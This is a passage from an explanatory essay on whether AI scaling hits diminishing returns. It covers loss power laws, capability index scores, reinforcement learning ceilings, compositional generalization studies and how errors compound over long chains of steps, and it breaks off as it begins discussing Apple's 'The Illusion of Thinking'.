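where H∞ is the uncertainty left after an unlimited amount of context. Taking β = 1 and γ = 0.3 as an illustration, four times as much data doubles the usable distance, which lowers the excess loss by 19%.

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.33 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and about 0.27 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Small transformers trained on these collections closely followed the predicted slopes, with no constants adjusted to fit. The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns whatever patterns lie within its usable distance, which the group expects to be false for shallow networks. The deep networks they tested were limited by too little evidence for long-range patterns, and any learner that relied on the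 same correlations would have had the same limit.

These explanations can't all be complete. Liu thinks the exponents come mainly from the architecture and are largely independent of power laws in the data, while Cagnetta and colleagues compute them from the data. They may partly be describing different situations, because Cagnetta's group studied models limited by a fixed collection of text and Liu mostly considers a single pass through fresh text. Training one architecture on languages with deliberately different statistics would help distinguish the two explanations. All of the explanations account for the observed curve without requiring mismatches that grow with the stack.

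### When lower loss matters more than it looks

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a proof works, and a model's probability of choosing that token correctly rises from 50% to 99%. Its average loss falls by less than 0.0007, too little to see on a scaling curve, but its proofs succeed about twice as often. Small gains in accuracy per step can also let a system complete much longer tasks.

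Lower loss can also bring very little benefit, as when a model learns the spelling habits of one website. Liu points out that a wide model and a deep one can have the same loss even though the wide one is better at recalling knowledge and the deep one at reasoning. Mathematical text is often easier for a good model to predict than a stranger's blog, because the blogger's choice of words is more arbitrary. So how hard people find a text is a poor guide to how much loss it contributes.

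*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes two claims about scaling. The first is that error rates fall as a power law of compute, which experiments could refute because it makes exact predictions. The second is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as errors fall. The paper argues that no experiment could refute this claim, since it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Researchers have to measure capability directly, and the available measurements are rougher than loss.

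### Capability scores from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra give these values for leading models:

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
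| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index rose by about 9 points a year between the first two models and about 16 a year between the last two, so there is no sign of a slowdown over time. But companies increased their spending on computation several-fold a year over the same period. If yearly gains are steady while computation grows exponentially, each point takes more computation than the one before. The points also have no natural size, so nobody can say whether the step from 150 to 160 is worth as much as the step from 130 to 140.

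Scores on hard mathematics have risen faster. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised set of 43, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, so it can no longer measure progress.

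The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch revised it in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 9% on the rest, so the corrections explain little of the rise. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, so its own models' scores warrant some caution.

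These results are hard to reconcile with a claim that AI systems made of learned parts had reached their limit in 2023 or 2025. They are much weaker evidence about scaling alone, because between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra developers changed the training text, added long chains of thought, expanded reinforcement learning, and gave models tools such as the ability to run programs. Any of these changes could account for a large part of the gain, and a system that uses ordinary software is no longer made only of learned parts.

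Networks with more layers have not been necessary either. The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 126 layers, while the more recent DeepSeek-V4 has 61 and Kimi K3 has 93. If anything, the scores are evidence that builders can get around diminishing returns from one kind of stacking by turning to another.

### Reinforcement learning curves that level off

Reinforcement learning has become a large part of this mixture, and its curves have a different shape. A program usually checks the model's answers and supplies the reward. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how the pass rate R on held-out problems depends on the training compute C. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

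$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the level the curve approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain. B controls how steep the curve is. If R₀ = 20%, A = 60% and B = 1, for example, the pass rate is 40% at C_mid and 50% at three times that compute. It reaches 56% at nine times and 58.6% at 27 times, but never exceeds 60%.

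This is the clearest case in the scaling literature of a ceiling rather than just shrinking returns. A pass rate has to level off somewhere because it can't exceed 100%, but the fitted ceilings were well below that. Khatri and colleagues found that many details of the training method mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while a few changed the ceiling itself. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last step raised the ceiling from about 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling.

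Changing the numerical precision moved the limit by nine points, so it is a limit of that training recipe. Part of it might still come from the learned components, and a better recipe might one day reveal that part. Khatri's group did not find a limit that every recipe shared.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. Letting the model think for about 100 times as long on each problem raised its score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. By Ord's reading, getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training. He estimated that a gain similar to one full GPT generation would take about a million times as much.

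Early increases were cheap because companies had been spending very little on this kind of training. Once it takes up as much of the budget as ordinary pretraining (the initial training on text), another tenfold increase is a serious expense. Ord based his estimates on a few charts for early reasoning models, and better training methods since then may have increased the performance gained from additional compute. Still, in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

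Reinforcement learning takes so much compute because its training signal contains little information. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning may give only a single pass or fail for an attempt thousands of tokens long, with no indication of which step went wrong. This shortage of information would remain even if every component of the model were perfectly regular.

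### The curves that Branwen and Marcus expect

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by the release of GPT-3 in 2020. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Branwen had expected the scaling curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss still followed the forecast line. GPT-3 also learned to do new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, without training designed to teach that.

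Branwen's explanation accepts that large networks are irregular inside. He describes a big model as a vast collection of small sub-models that average out. Sub-models that memorize, or rely on surface features, are easy to learn and dominate at first. But as the data grows, a table of memorized sums, for example, would have to become enormous. Eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts all the sums is one that does arithmetic. On this view, a larger and more varied training set makes bad parts harder to rely on, which leaves less for a designer to do.

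Marcus sees the same mass of data as a symptom of poor generalization. He cites a preprint that found that models of images and text need exponentially more data for each equal gain in accuracy on tasks they weren't specifically trained for. For example, if accuracy rose by 10 points with every tenfold increase in data, and 1,000 examples gave 40%, reaching 90% would take 100 million examples. Rare cases never have that many, and Marcus expects the demand for data to exceed the supply eventually.

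People need far less practice than AI systems do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that Florida required 50 hours of supervised driving before a driving test, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. The article also quotes Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, who compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has small holes.

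The two sides expect similar curves on familiar material. Whether loss follows a power law or accuracy rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in data, each equal improvement takes more resources than the last. Branwen expects the scaling trend to continue for a long way, with new abilities appearing as the model crosses thresholds. Marcus expects progress on familiar cases to slow as data runs short, and performance on cases unlike the training data to stay low throughout.

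The FrontierMath results favour Branwen, though not decisively. Few people in 2020 would have placed research-level mathematics close to a language model's training examples. Marcus could reply that reinforcement learning on mathematics enlarged the region those examples cover, and that the models had tools. That may be true, but unless critics define the region before the test, they can redraw it afterwards to include whatever a model has done. Branwen's side has a similar problem, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin identified, if it counts any new ability as a success after the event.

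*Transformer* reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that most leading researchers expect it to keep improving models in the near future. Many of them still want something beyond scaling. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, estimates a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

### Shortages of data, power and money

Scaling could stop for lack of data, money or electricity, even if the components themselves impose no limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion training tokens. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. A model ten times larger would need 2,000 trillion. Developers can repeat text or generate more of it, and Liu argues that the number of training steps is what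 matters once the data is varied and good enough. Scaling also requires money for processors and enough electricity to run them, and each row of the Chinchilla table takes 100 times as much computation as the row above.

If a company ran out of text or money, its scaling curve would end, with the last models it trained still on the trend line. A failure of the parts to combine would instead bend the curve upward from that line while data and compute were still growing.

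A bend in a scaling curve could have causes other than irregular components. Poor numerical precision, a badly chosen learning rate or a residual stream that grows too fast can all make large models fall short of a forecast from small ones. Engineers must fix many such problems before training at scale works. A bend would be stronger evidence that irregular components were responsible if it persisted across several architectures and training methods, measured on fresh data with a properly fitted curve. The published scaling results described here show no such bend. However, the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found would make a gentle bend just beyond the tested range hard to predict.

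## Combining learned skills in new ways

Many tasks need several skills at once, often in combinations that never appeared in the training data. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle these new combinations after learning the parts only in other combinations. A model without it would need new examples for every combination, so stacking skills would require a huge amount of training data.

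The number of combinations grows very quickly. Sixteen skills taken three at a time give

$$\binom{16}{3} = \frac{16 \times 15 \times 14}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 560$$

tasks, which a training set could easily cover. A thousand skills taken five at a time give about 8.25 trillion. One example of each, at 100 tokens apiece, would take 825 trillion tokens, well over twice the 300 trillion or so that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for usable public human text. So a model that has to learn each combination separately will run out of examples. One that learns the thousand skills and a general way of joining them might not.

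In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used his point about the red and blue blocks to argue that neural networks could not explain how people can think of both arrangements. They thought the mind builds both thoughts from the same symbols by the same rules. A network, they argued, might learn to handle one arrangement but not the other, so handling both would be luck unless the network was only the hardware running a system of symbols. Their argument is about what an architecture guarantees, but a trained network might combine its skills reliably without that guarantee, and only experiments can show whether it does.

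### Multiplication and word trails

For several years, experimental results mostly supported the sceptics. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on tasks that break down into simple operations, such as long multiplication, which requires only single-digit products, carrying and addition. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, but only 4% of four-digit by four-digit ones. The group also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved almost all problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but almost none of the larger ones.

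Dziri and colleagues then drew each calculation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate result, and searched the training data for pieces of the same graph. The problems the model answered correctly tended to have pieces that had appeared often in training. They concluded that the model was matching familiar stretches of calculation and had not learned a general method.

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues measured how much training a model needs to learn a combined skill. In one task, the model follows a trail through a list of short words. Given "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", it starts at "ab" and outputs the word to its right, "xy". It then looks for the word that begins with "ab", finds "ab4fq", and outputs that word's neighbour, "wv7ql". No word begins with "fq", so the trail ends. The training data also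 included four simpler tasks, such as copying a list backwards or following the trail without reporting neighbours, which together used every operation in the combined task.

A transformer with 150 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned all the simpler tasks. If it had reused them, it should have needed few extra examples to learn the full task. It needed about a million, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks together, and leaving those tasks out of the training made little difference. The other three combined tasks, including multiplication, also took more examples than their parts did in total. A search program that was given the simple operations as ready-made parts learned the full trail task from a single example.

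This is good evidence that designed parts can be far easier to combine than learned ones. But the transformer did eventually learn the task, so the result is not evidence of a ceiling. It was also a small model with no general knowledge of language. Large models also did badly at first. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro never completed the trail task in text, even with worked examples, and GPT-4 scored only 19% when it could write and run code. But OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 70% when Thomm and colleagues described the procedure to it.

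### Which combinations the training data must include

Extra layers help small language models with new combinations only up to a point, so researchers have also varied the training data. In *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) generated large families of artificial tasks from M modules, each of which is a table of weights. To make a task, they choose up to K modules, give each a strength from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and add them together to form a small network. A second, ordinary network receives an input and a description of the task, and has to produce the small network's output. Choosing exactly three of 16 modules gives 560 selections, and six possible strengths for each chosen module give 560 × 6³, or 120,960, tasks.

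The researchers kept some tasks out of the training and scored the ordinary network on those using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a network that always predicts the average. With 16 modules and up to three chosen, the network scored between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six ways they tried of describing a task, including written instructions and a few worked examples. Larger networks did better on the held-out tasks, even though their extra capacity could have led them to memorize the training tasks instead. The number of training tasks a network needed grew more slowly than the size of the family, so larger families required training on a smaller share of the possible tasks.

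Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can reproduce such a family, to any chosen accuracy, with a number of neurons proportional to M. Memorizing every task would take exponentially more capacity. The general solution therefore becomes much simpler than memorization as the family grows, which may be why training produces it.

The training tasks still have to include every module, because a network cannot learn a module that never appears, and they have to link the modules to one another. Suppose that the 16 modules fall into two groups of eight and that no training task mixes the groups. Then at most 112 of the 560 selections can appear in training, and the other 448 all mix the groups. Two families of tasks can agree on all 112 and disagree on the mixtures, so no learner, however regular its parts, could tell from the training data which family is the right one.

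Experiments with images show that the amount of training data is a poor guide to whether a model can combine what it has learned in new ways. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to name two attributes of a picture, such as shape and colour. In one test, each attribute had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, so every square might be red, every circle blue and every triangle green. Even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on new ones. This is unsurprising, since nothing in such data separates redness from squareness. But when each value appeared in two combinations, accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits still fell by around 78% on new pairings of digit and colour.

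Adding combinations worked much better than adding pictures. Once the training data included more than three-quarters of the possible pairs, accuracy on the rest passed 90% for most of the datasets. The networks' internal vectors had also become close to sums of parts, with one vector for the colour and another for the shape. In a network where this holds exactly,

$$u_{\text{blue circle}} = u_{\text{blue square}} + u_{\text{red circle}} - u_{\text{red square}}$$

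so three familiar combinations determine a fourth that the network has never seen. Uselis and colleagues proved that in this ideal case two combinations per value are enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, a classifier could learn from 20 pairs and get the other 80 right.

Large pretrained image models, including OpenAI's CLIP, generalize only partly to new combinations. They recognized new combinations better than chance, and some attributes almost perfectly, but all of them improved when a classifier built on their features was trained on more varied pairs. One reason may be that even huge image collections leave out most combinations. LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, includes few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple". The results for networks trained from scratch are somewhat inflated, because the group used the test set to choose the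 best version of each network.

These two studies seem to disagree about whether scale helps because they scaled different things. Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations, while the other study's fourfold increase in pictures only repeated combinations it already had. The studies differ more on how much variety is enough. Nobody could supply three-quarters of 8.25 trillion combinations, so language models depend on the required share shrinking as the number of skills grows, as it did in Redhardt's artificial tasks.

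### When the parts are clean and the result is wrong

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that supplying a network with features such as colour and shape already separated is not enough to make it combine them in new ways. They trained networks to draw a single blurred spot at a given position, with the horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y entering through different neurons. The training data left out every spot in one region of the picture, although each value of x and each value of y appeared in spots elsewhere.

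When the researchers asked for a spot in the missing region, the networks drew several spots, overlaying training pictures that shared the requested x or y coordinate. Measurements at each layer showed that the two coordinates started out separate and became more mixed closer to the output.

The networks did much better when the training data included stripes. A vertical stripe shows what one value of x looks like at every height, and a horizontal stripe does the same for y. For a picture N pixels wide, N stripes of each kind and a modest number of spots were enough. With spots alone, the number of training pictures had to grow as N³, so doubling the picture's width required eight times as many instead of twice as many. Another remedy, which used no extra data, gave each coordinate value its own picture-sized grid inside the network and penalized complicated grids during training.

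Regular parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Kumar and colleagues' network copied the skull correctly despite its disorderly internal structure, while Liang and colleagues' network produced the wrong output even though its parts were perfectly separate. How that network's later layers used the two coordinates depended on its architecture and training examples. Drawing spots is a toy problem, though, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that their remedies would work in every network.

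### Learning to compose by trial and error

The studies so far used networks that learned by imitating correct outputs. Reinforcement learning lets a model try its own ways of combining skills. Sceptics doubted that this taught language models anything new, because the original model often solves nearly as many problems as the trained one if it gets enough attempts at each. Reinforcement learning might therefore only make rare successes more common.

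Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that a model could not have learned them beforehand. For instance, one function might turn "kqz" into "k-q-z", and another might move the first character to the end. A language model first learned each function separately. Applying the second function to the output of the first is a composition of depth 2, and in this example it gives "-q-zk".

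Further reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. Reinforcement learning on compositions of depth 2 taught it to do so, and the ability carried over to depths the model had never practised. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% at depth 3 and about 15% at depth 4. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills.

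Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, a supervised method in which a model attempts each problem many times and is then trained to imitate its correct attempts. They used the same problems and saw none of the same gains. They think the sceptics' point about repeated attempts holds only for tasks on which the original model already does fairly well.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, reached a similar result on a symbol-rewriting task, where they knew all of the model's training data and could check each of its steps. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped only at first.

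Other experiments gave more mixed results. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If supervised training had already included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without such examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, are more pessimistic. In their tests on writing small programs, a handful of supervised examples that allowed no shortcut taught models to compose, but ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved the skill but did not extend it to deeper compositions.

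Part of this disagreement may come from how often a model succeeds before reinforcement learning begins, because the method needs some correct answers to reward. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, it will solve about 81% of problems at least once. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it will solve fewer than 2%. A model with no experience of chaining may therefore never receive the reward that would teach it to chain. That would reconcile Yuan's result with *Select and Improve*, but not with Ma and Anand's finding that reinforcement learning adds no depth.

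It also matters whether the rewarded problems require combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately and often scored above 69% on each, but in nearly every case they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on single skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks improved performance on both kinds of task.

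*Composition-RL* (2026) applies this lesson to ordinary mathematics problems. It joins two existing problems so that the model needs the answer to the first before it can solve the second. Models that practised on such pairs then tried chains of three. Their average accuracy over eight attempts, compared with models that had practised on single problems, was as follows:

| Model size | Practice on single problems | Practice on pairs |
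|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Since a computer can join problems automatically, developers can make many of these exercises without writing new problems. But the chains of three closely resemble the pairs, so the gains may be smaller when the parts fit together differently.

The shape of a combination can matter as much as its length. In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, they can make 31 as (3 × 7) + (2 × 5), or 28 as 7 × (5 − (3 − 2)). In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that what models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to larger sets of numbers and to arrangements that had not appeared in training. The models mastered balanced arrangements, like the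 first, before deep, lopsided ones, and stayed weak on those nested on the right, like the second. This might be because a model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to "7 ×" before it writes the bracket.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two ways of using supervised training. Using it to teach a small Llama model the separate skills, then applying reinforcement learning, gave 37% accuracy on combinations outside the model's training. Supervised training directly on combined problems did better on familiar combinations but worse on new ones. Scores on familiar combinations can therefore favour the wrong training method if the aim is to build further on what a model knows.

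### Making harder lessons out of easier answers

Both kinds of training need either correct answers or a way to check attempts, and these get harder to provide as tasks outgrow what people can easily solve. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied a way for a model to produce its own training examples. The model answers the parts of a problem, a fixed rule joins the answers, and the model then trains on the result as though it were the correct answer to the whole problem. After each round the model can handle larger parts, and the process repeats.

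Combining learned skills worked on several simple tasks. Over 12 rounds, a small transformer that could navigate one room learned to find routes through up to 13 connected rooms. The researchers made each training example by joining the model's routes through smaller spaces with the moves along the corridor between them. Another transformer started with sums of 3 to 7 digits and progressed to 23. Training the models on their own direct answers to the larger problems helped little or not at all on either task.

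The joined answers do not have to be perfect. Let ε be the probability that at least one part is wrong, and ξ the probability that the joining rule gives a wrong result even when every part is right. The joined answer is then wrong at most a fraction ε + ξ of the time, so it is a better lesson than the model's direct answer whenever

$$\epsilon + \xi < \rho_{\text{direct}}$$

where ρ_direct is the model's error rate when it tackles the whole problem in one go. For example, if a problem has three parts and the model gets each wrong 5% of the time, ε is at most 15%. If the rule fails another 5% of the time, no more than 20% of the lessons are wrong. A model that gets 40% of the whole problems wrong has something to gain from them. The bound holds even if the model tends to make its mistakes together.

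Shin and colleagues identified three ways the method fails. The simplest is that the components are not reliable enough. A model that started out solving 99.4% of single rooms finished with an average accuracy of 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% finished at 19.4%. The gap between the models grew from about 20 percentage points to more than 60.

A wrong joining rule causes a different kind of failure that better parts cannot fix. To add 1160 and 2245, the rule in the experiment split the numbers into blocks, added 11 and 22 to get 33, added 60 and 45 to get 105, and joined the results as 33105 instead of 3405. Both block sums were correct, but the rule had no way to carry a digit from one block to the next. Training on answers made this way helped at first and then made the model worse. Removing every sum with a carry between blocks from the training data restored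 the progress. The model could then solve even sums with those carries, perhaps because it had learned to carry digits within blocks.

Removing bad lessons can work less well when some answers never appear in the lessons that remain. One task asked for the longest run of a repeated symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 makes a run of six 1s, but the longest run in either half is four, so the rule wrongly outputs four. If the researchers remove such cases, no remaining lesson has a run longer than those in its parts. Accuracy fell close to zero when the joined run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. Such strings were rare, so these failures had little effect on the overall score.

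Gaps in coverage also lowered accuracy in a more practical test, where a 2-billion-parameter model wrote chains of computer commands. The model had learned all 119 commands separately, but its training on chains left out 30 of them. Its ability to chain the other 89 only partly carried over to those 30. Accuracy averaged 88% on chains whose commands had all appeared in the chain training, 73% when one command had not, and 46% when none had.

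The method worked better as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a substitute for it. On five-step versions of Yuan's string tasks, a small model trained with reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward. After brief training on joined answers, only 77% of which were correct, it improved steadily with reinforcement learning. The joined answers only had to be good enough for the model to start succeeding occasionally. On short Python programs, where reinforcement learning worked by itself, the same preparation led to slightly better results with half as much generated text.

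### Tasks that do not come in parts

Researchers supplied the parts in nearly all these experiments. Shin and colleagues broke down each problem and provided the rule for joining the answers. Yuan and colleagues specified the functions and their order. But someone who asks an AI system to find out why a company is losing customers cannot provide such a list, so the system has to choose the parts. The parts may also interact in ways nobody has listed, as the blocks did in the addition task.

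There is some evidence that models can learn to break a task into parts. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained models together with a harness, the software that controls what text goes into each model call and what happens to the output. An ordinary harness adds every action and result to one growing record, which soon looks unlike anything in the training data. Their preferred design keeps a long document outside the model. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model, and combines the answers. Each call therefore receives a short, familiar kind of problem, even if the whole task is new.

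After reinforcement learning on short tasks only, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the harness improved less on them. The training also transferred between subjects. Practice at finding documents with similar writing styles helped the system find similar mathematics problems, because the two tasks need much the same plan. On one benchmark where the researchers could check the separate calls, those calls were about as accurate on the new tasks as on the training ones. The model had learned a way of dividing up the work that did not depend on the length or subject of the documents.

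Zhang and colleagues still describe current language models as unreliable at combining what they know. They warn that scaling will bring slower returns than it should if each new field needs its own training data, even when a model can already do every part of the work. This difficulty is a much better-supported reason to expect diminishing returns than the irregular shape of learned components, and it depends on how people train and connect models.

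Some open-ended work already meets the main conditions. In mathematics and programming, models know many of the basic skills well, developers can generate endless new combinations, and a program can often check the result. Models can succeed there even on combinations that were not in the training data. The conditions are harder to meet in work such as advising a government or planning a long research programme, where the outcome may take years to appear and it may never be clear which part of the plan was at fault. Researchers can divide such work into familiar pieces, but the benchmarks in these studies all have checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the pieces will work when recombined.

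## How errors build up over a chain of steps

Dividing a long task into familiar pieces helps only if the system gets the pieces right. Step accuracy is the probability that it does one step correctly. Suppose that this probability is p at every step, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that nothing repairs a mistake. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then

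$$P(n) = p^n$$

With a step accuracy of 99%, a system completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The horizon length is the longest task that the system completes with some stated probability s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and solving for n gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
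|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

### One formula, two conclusions

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, used this law against language models in a 2023 debate at New York University. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", "autoregressive" meaning that they write one token at a time. He argued that every token might stray from the set of acceptable answers, so the probability that an answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. If one token in 1,000 goes wrong, an answer of 2,000 tokens is right about 14% of the time.

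The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every bad token as a fatal error. A stray token is often harmless, and a model that writes down a wrong intermediate result can sometimes correct it a few lines later. The formula should therefore use the rate of fatal, unrepaired mistakes, which may be far lower than the rate of bad tokens.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from assumptions like LeCun's but reaches the hopeful conclusion that the length of task a system can complete can keep doubling even as gains in step accuracy shrink. When accuracy is high, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a system has a 50% chance of completing without error) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires raising step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, and the next doubling requires only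 another 0.3 points. A rise from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

This reply holds only if the error rate keeps falling. If a blind spot made a model fail one step in 1,000 no matter how large the model grew, its 50% horizon could never pass 693 steps without some form of correction. Diminishing returns in step accuracy are harmless if accuracy still approaches 100%, but any ceiling below that limits the length of the chain.

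All of this also applies to parts that aren't learned. An assembly line with 1,000 stations, each of which works 99.9% of the time, makes a flawless product only 37% of the time, even if every station meets its specification. Irregularity would make chains of steps worse than that only if it kept p, the chance that a step succeeds, low or made p fall as the chain gets longer.

### Keeping a running sum

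Sinha and colleagues looked for such a fall with a task so simple that length would be the only difficulty. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and planning the model needed.

The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it were right on at most about 95.5% of turns.

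Larger models lasted for many more steps, although the smaller ones could already do a single step correctly, and the gains from increasing size did not seem to shrink as models grew. Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each model family. They also found that taking a vote among repeated answers did not give the same benefit as using a larger model.

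Step accuracy counts a step as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went by. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free record, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn because the input was longer. Adding errors to the record lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from long inputs, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

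Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way. The likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Self-conditioning is the clearest support so far for the fourth premise of the stacking argument. A mistake changes the input to every later step, and the model is less reliable on the changed input, so errors produce more errors, which would not usually happen on an assembly line.

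But the effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, as reinforcement learning had trained them to do. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have led them to produce correct answers rather than likely text. It may also have helped that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh on each turn. For models that did not reason first, removing old turns from the record also helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

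Reasoning also allowed models to do many more steps in a single turn. When they had to answer at once, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models of 2025 could not reliably add even six numbers. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each reasoning model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Developers have since replaced all these models. Under the simple law, 432 steps at 80% means a step accuracy of about 99.95%, and 2,176 steps means about 99.99%. A short test would not reveal this difference, but it allowed GPT-5 to add a list five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet could.

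A sum is an easy chain because a model could add the numbers in groups and combine the results. In real work, a wrong step can also change which steps come next. Sinha and colleagues found signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one where an agent shops on a simulated website, but they regard success on the summing task as necessary but not sufficient for long work.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

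In "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. Many readers took the paper as evidence that the models had never really reasoned.

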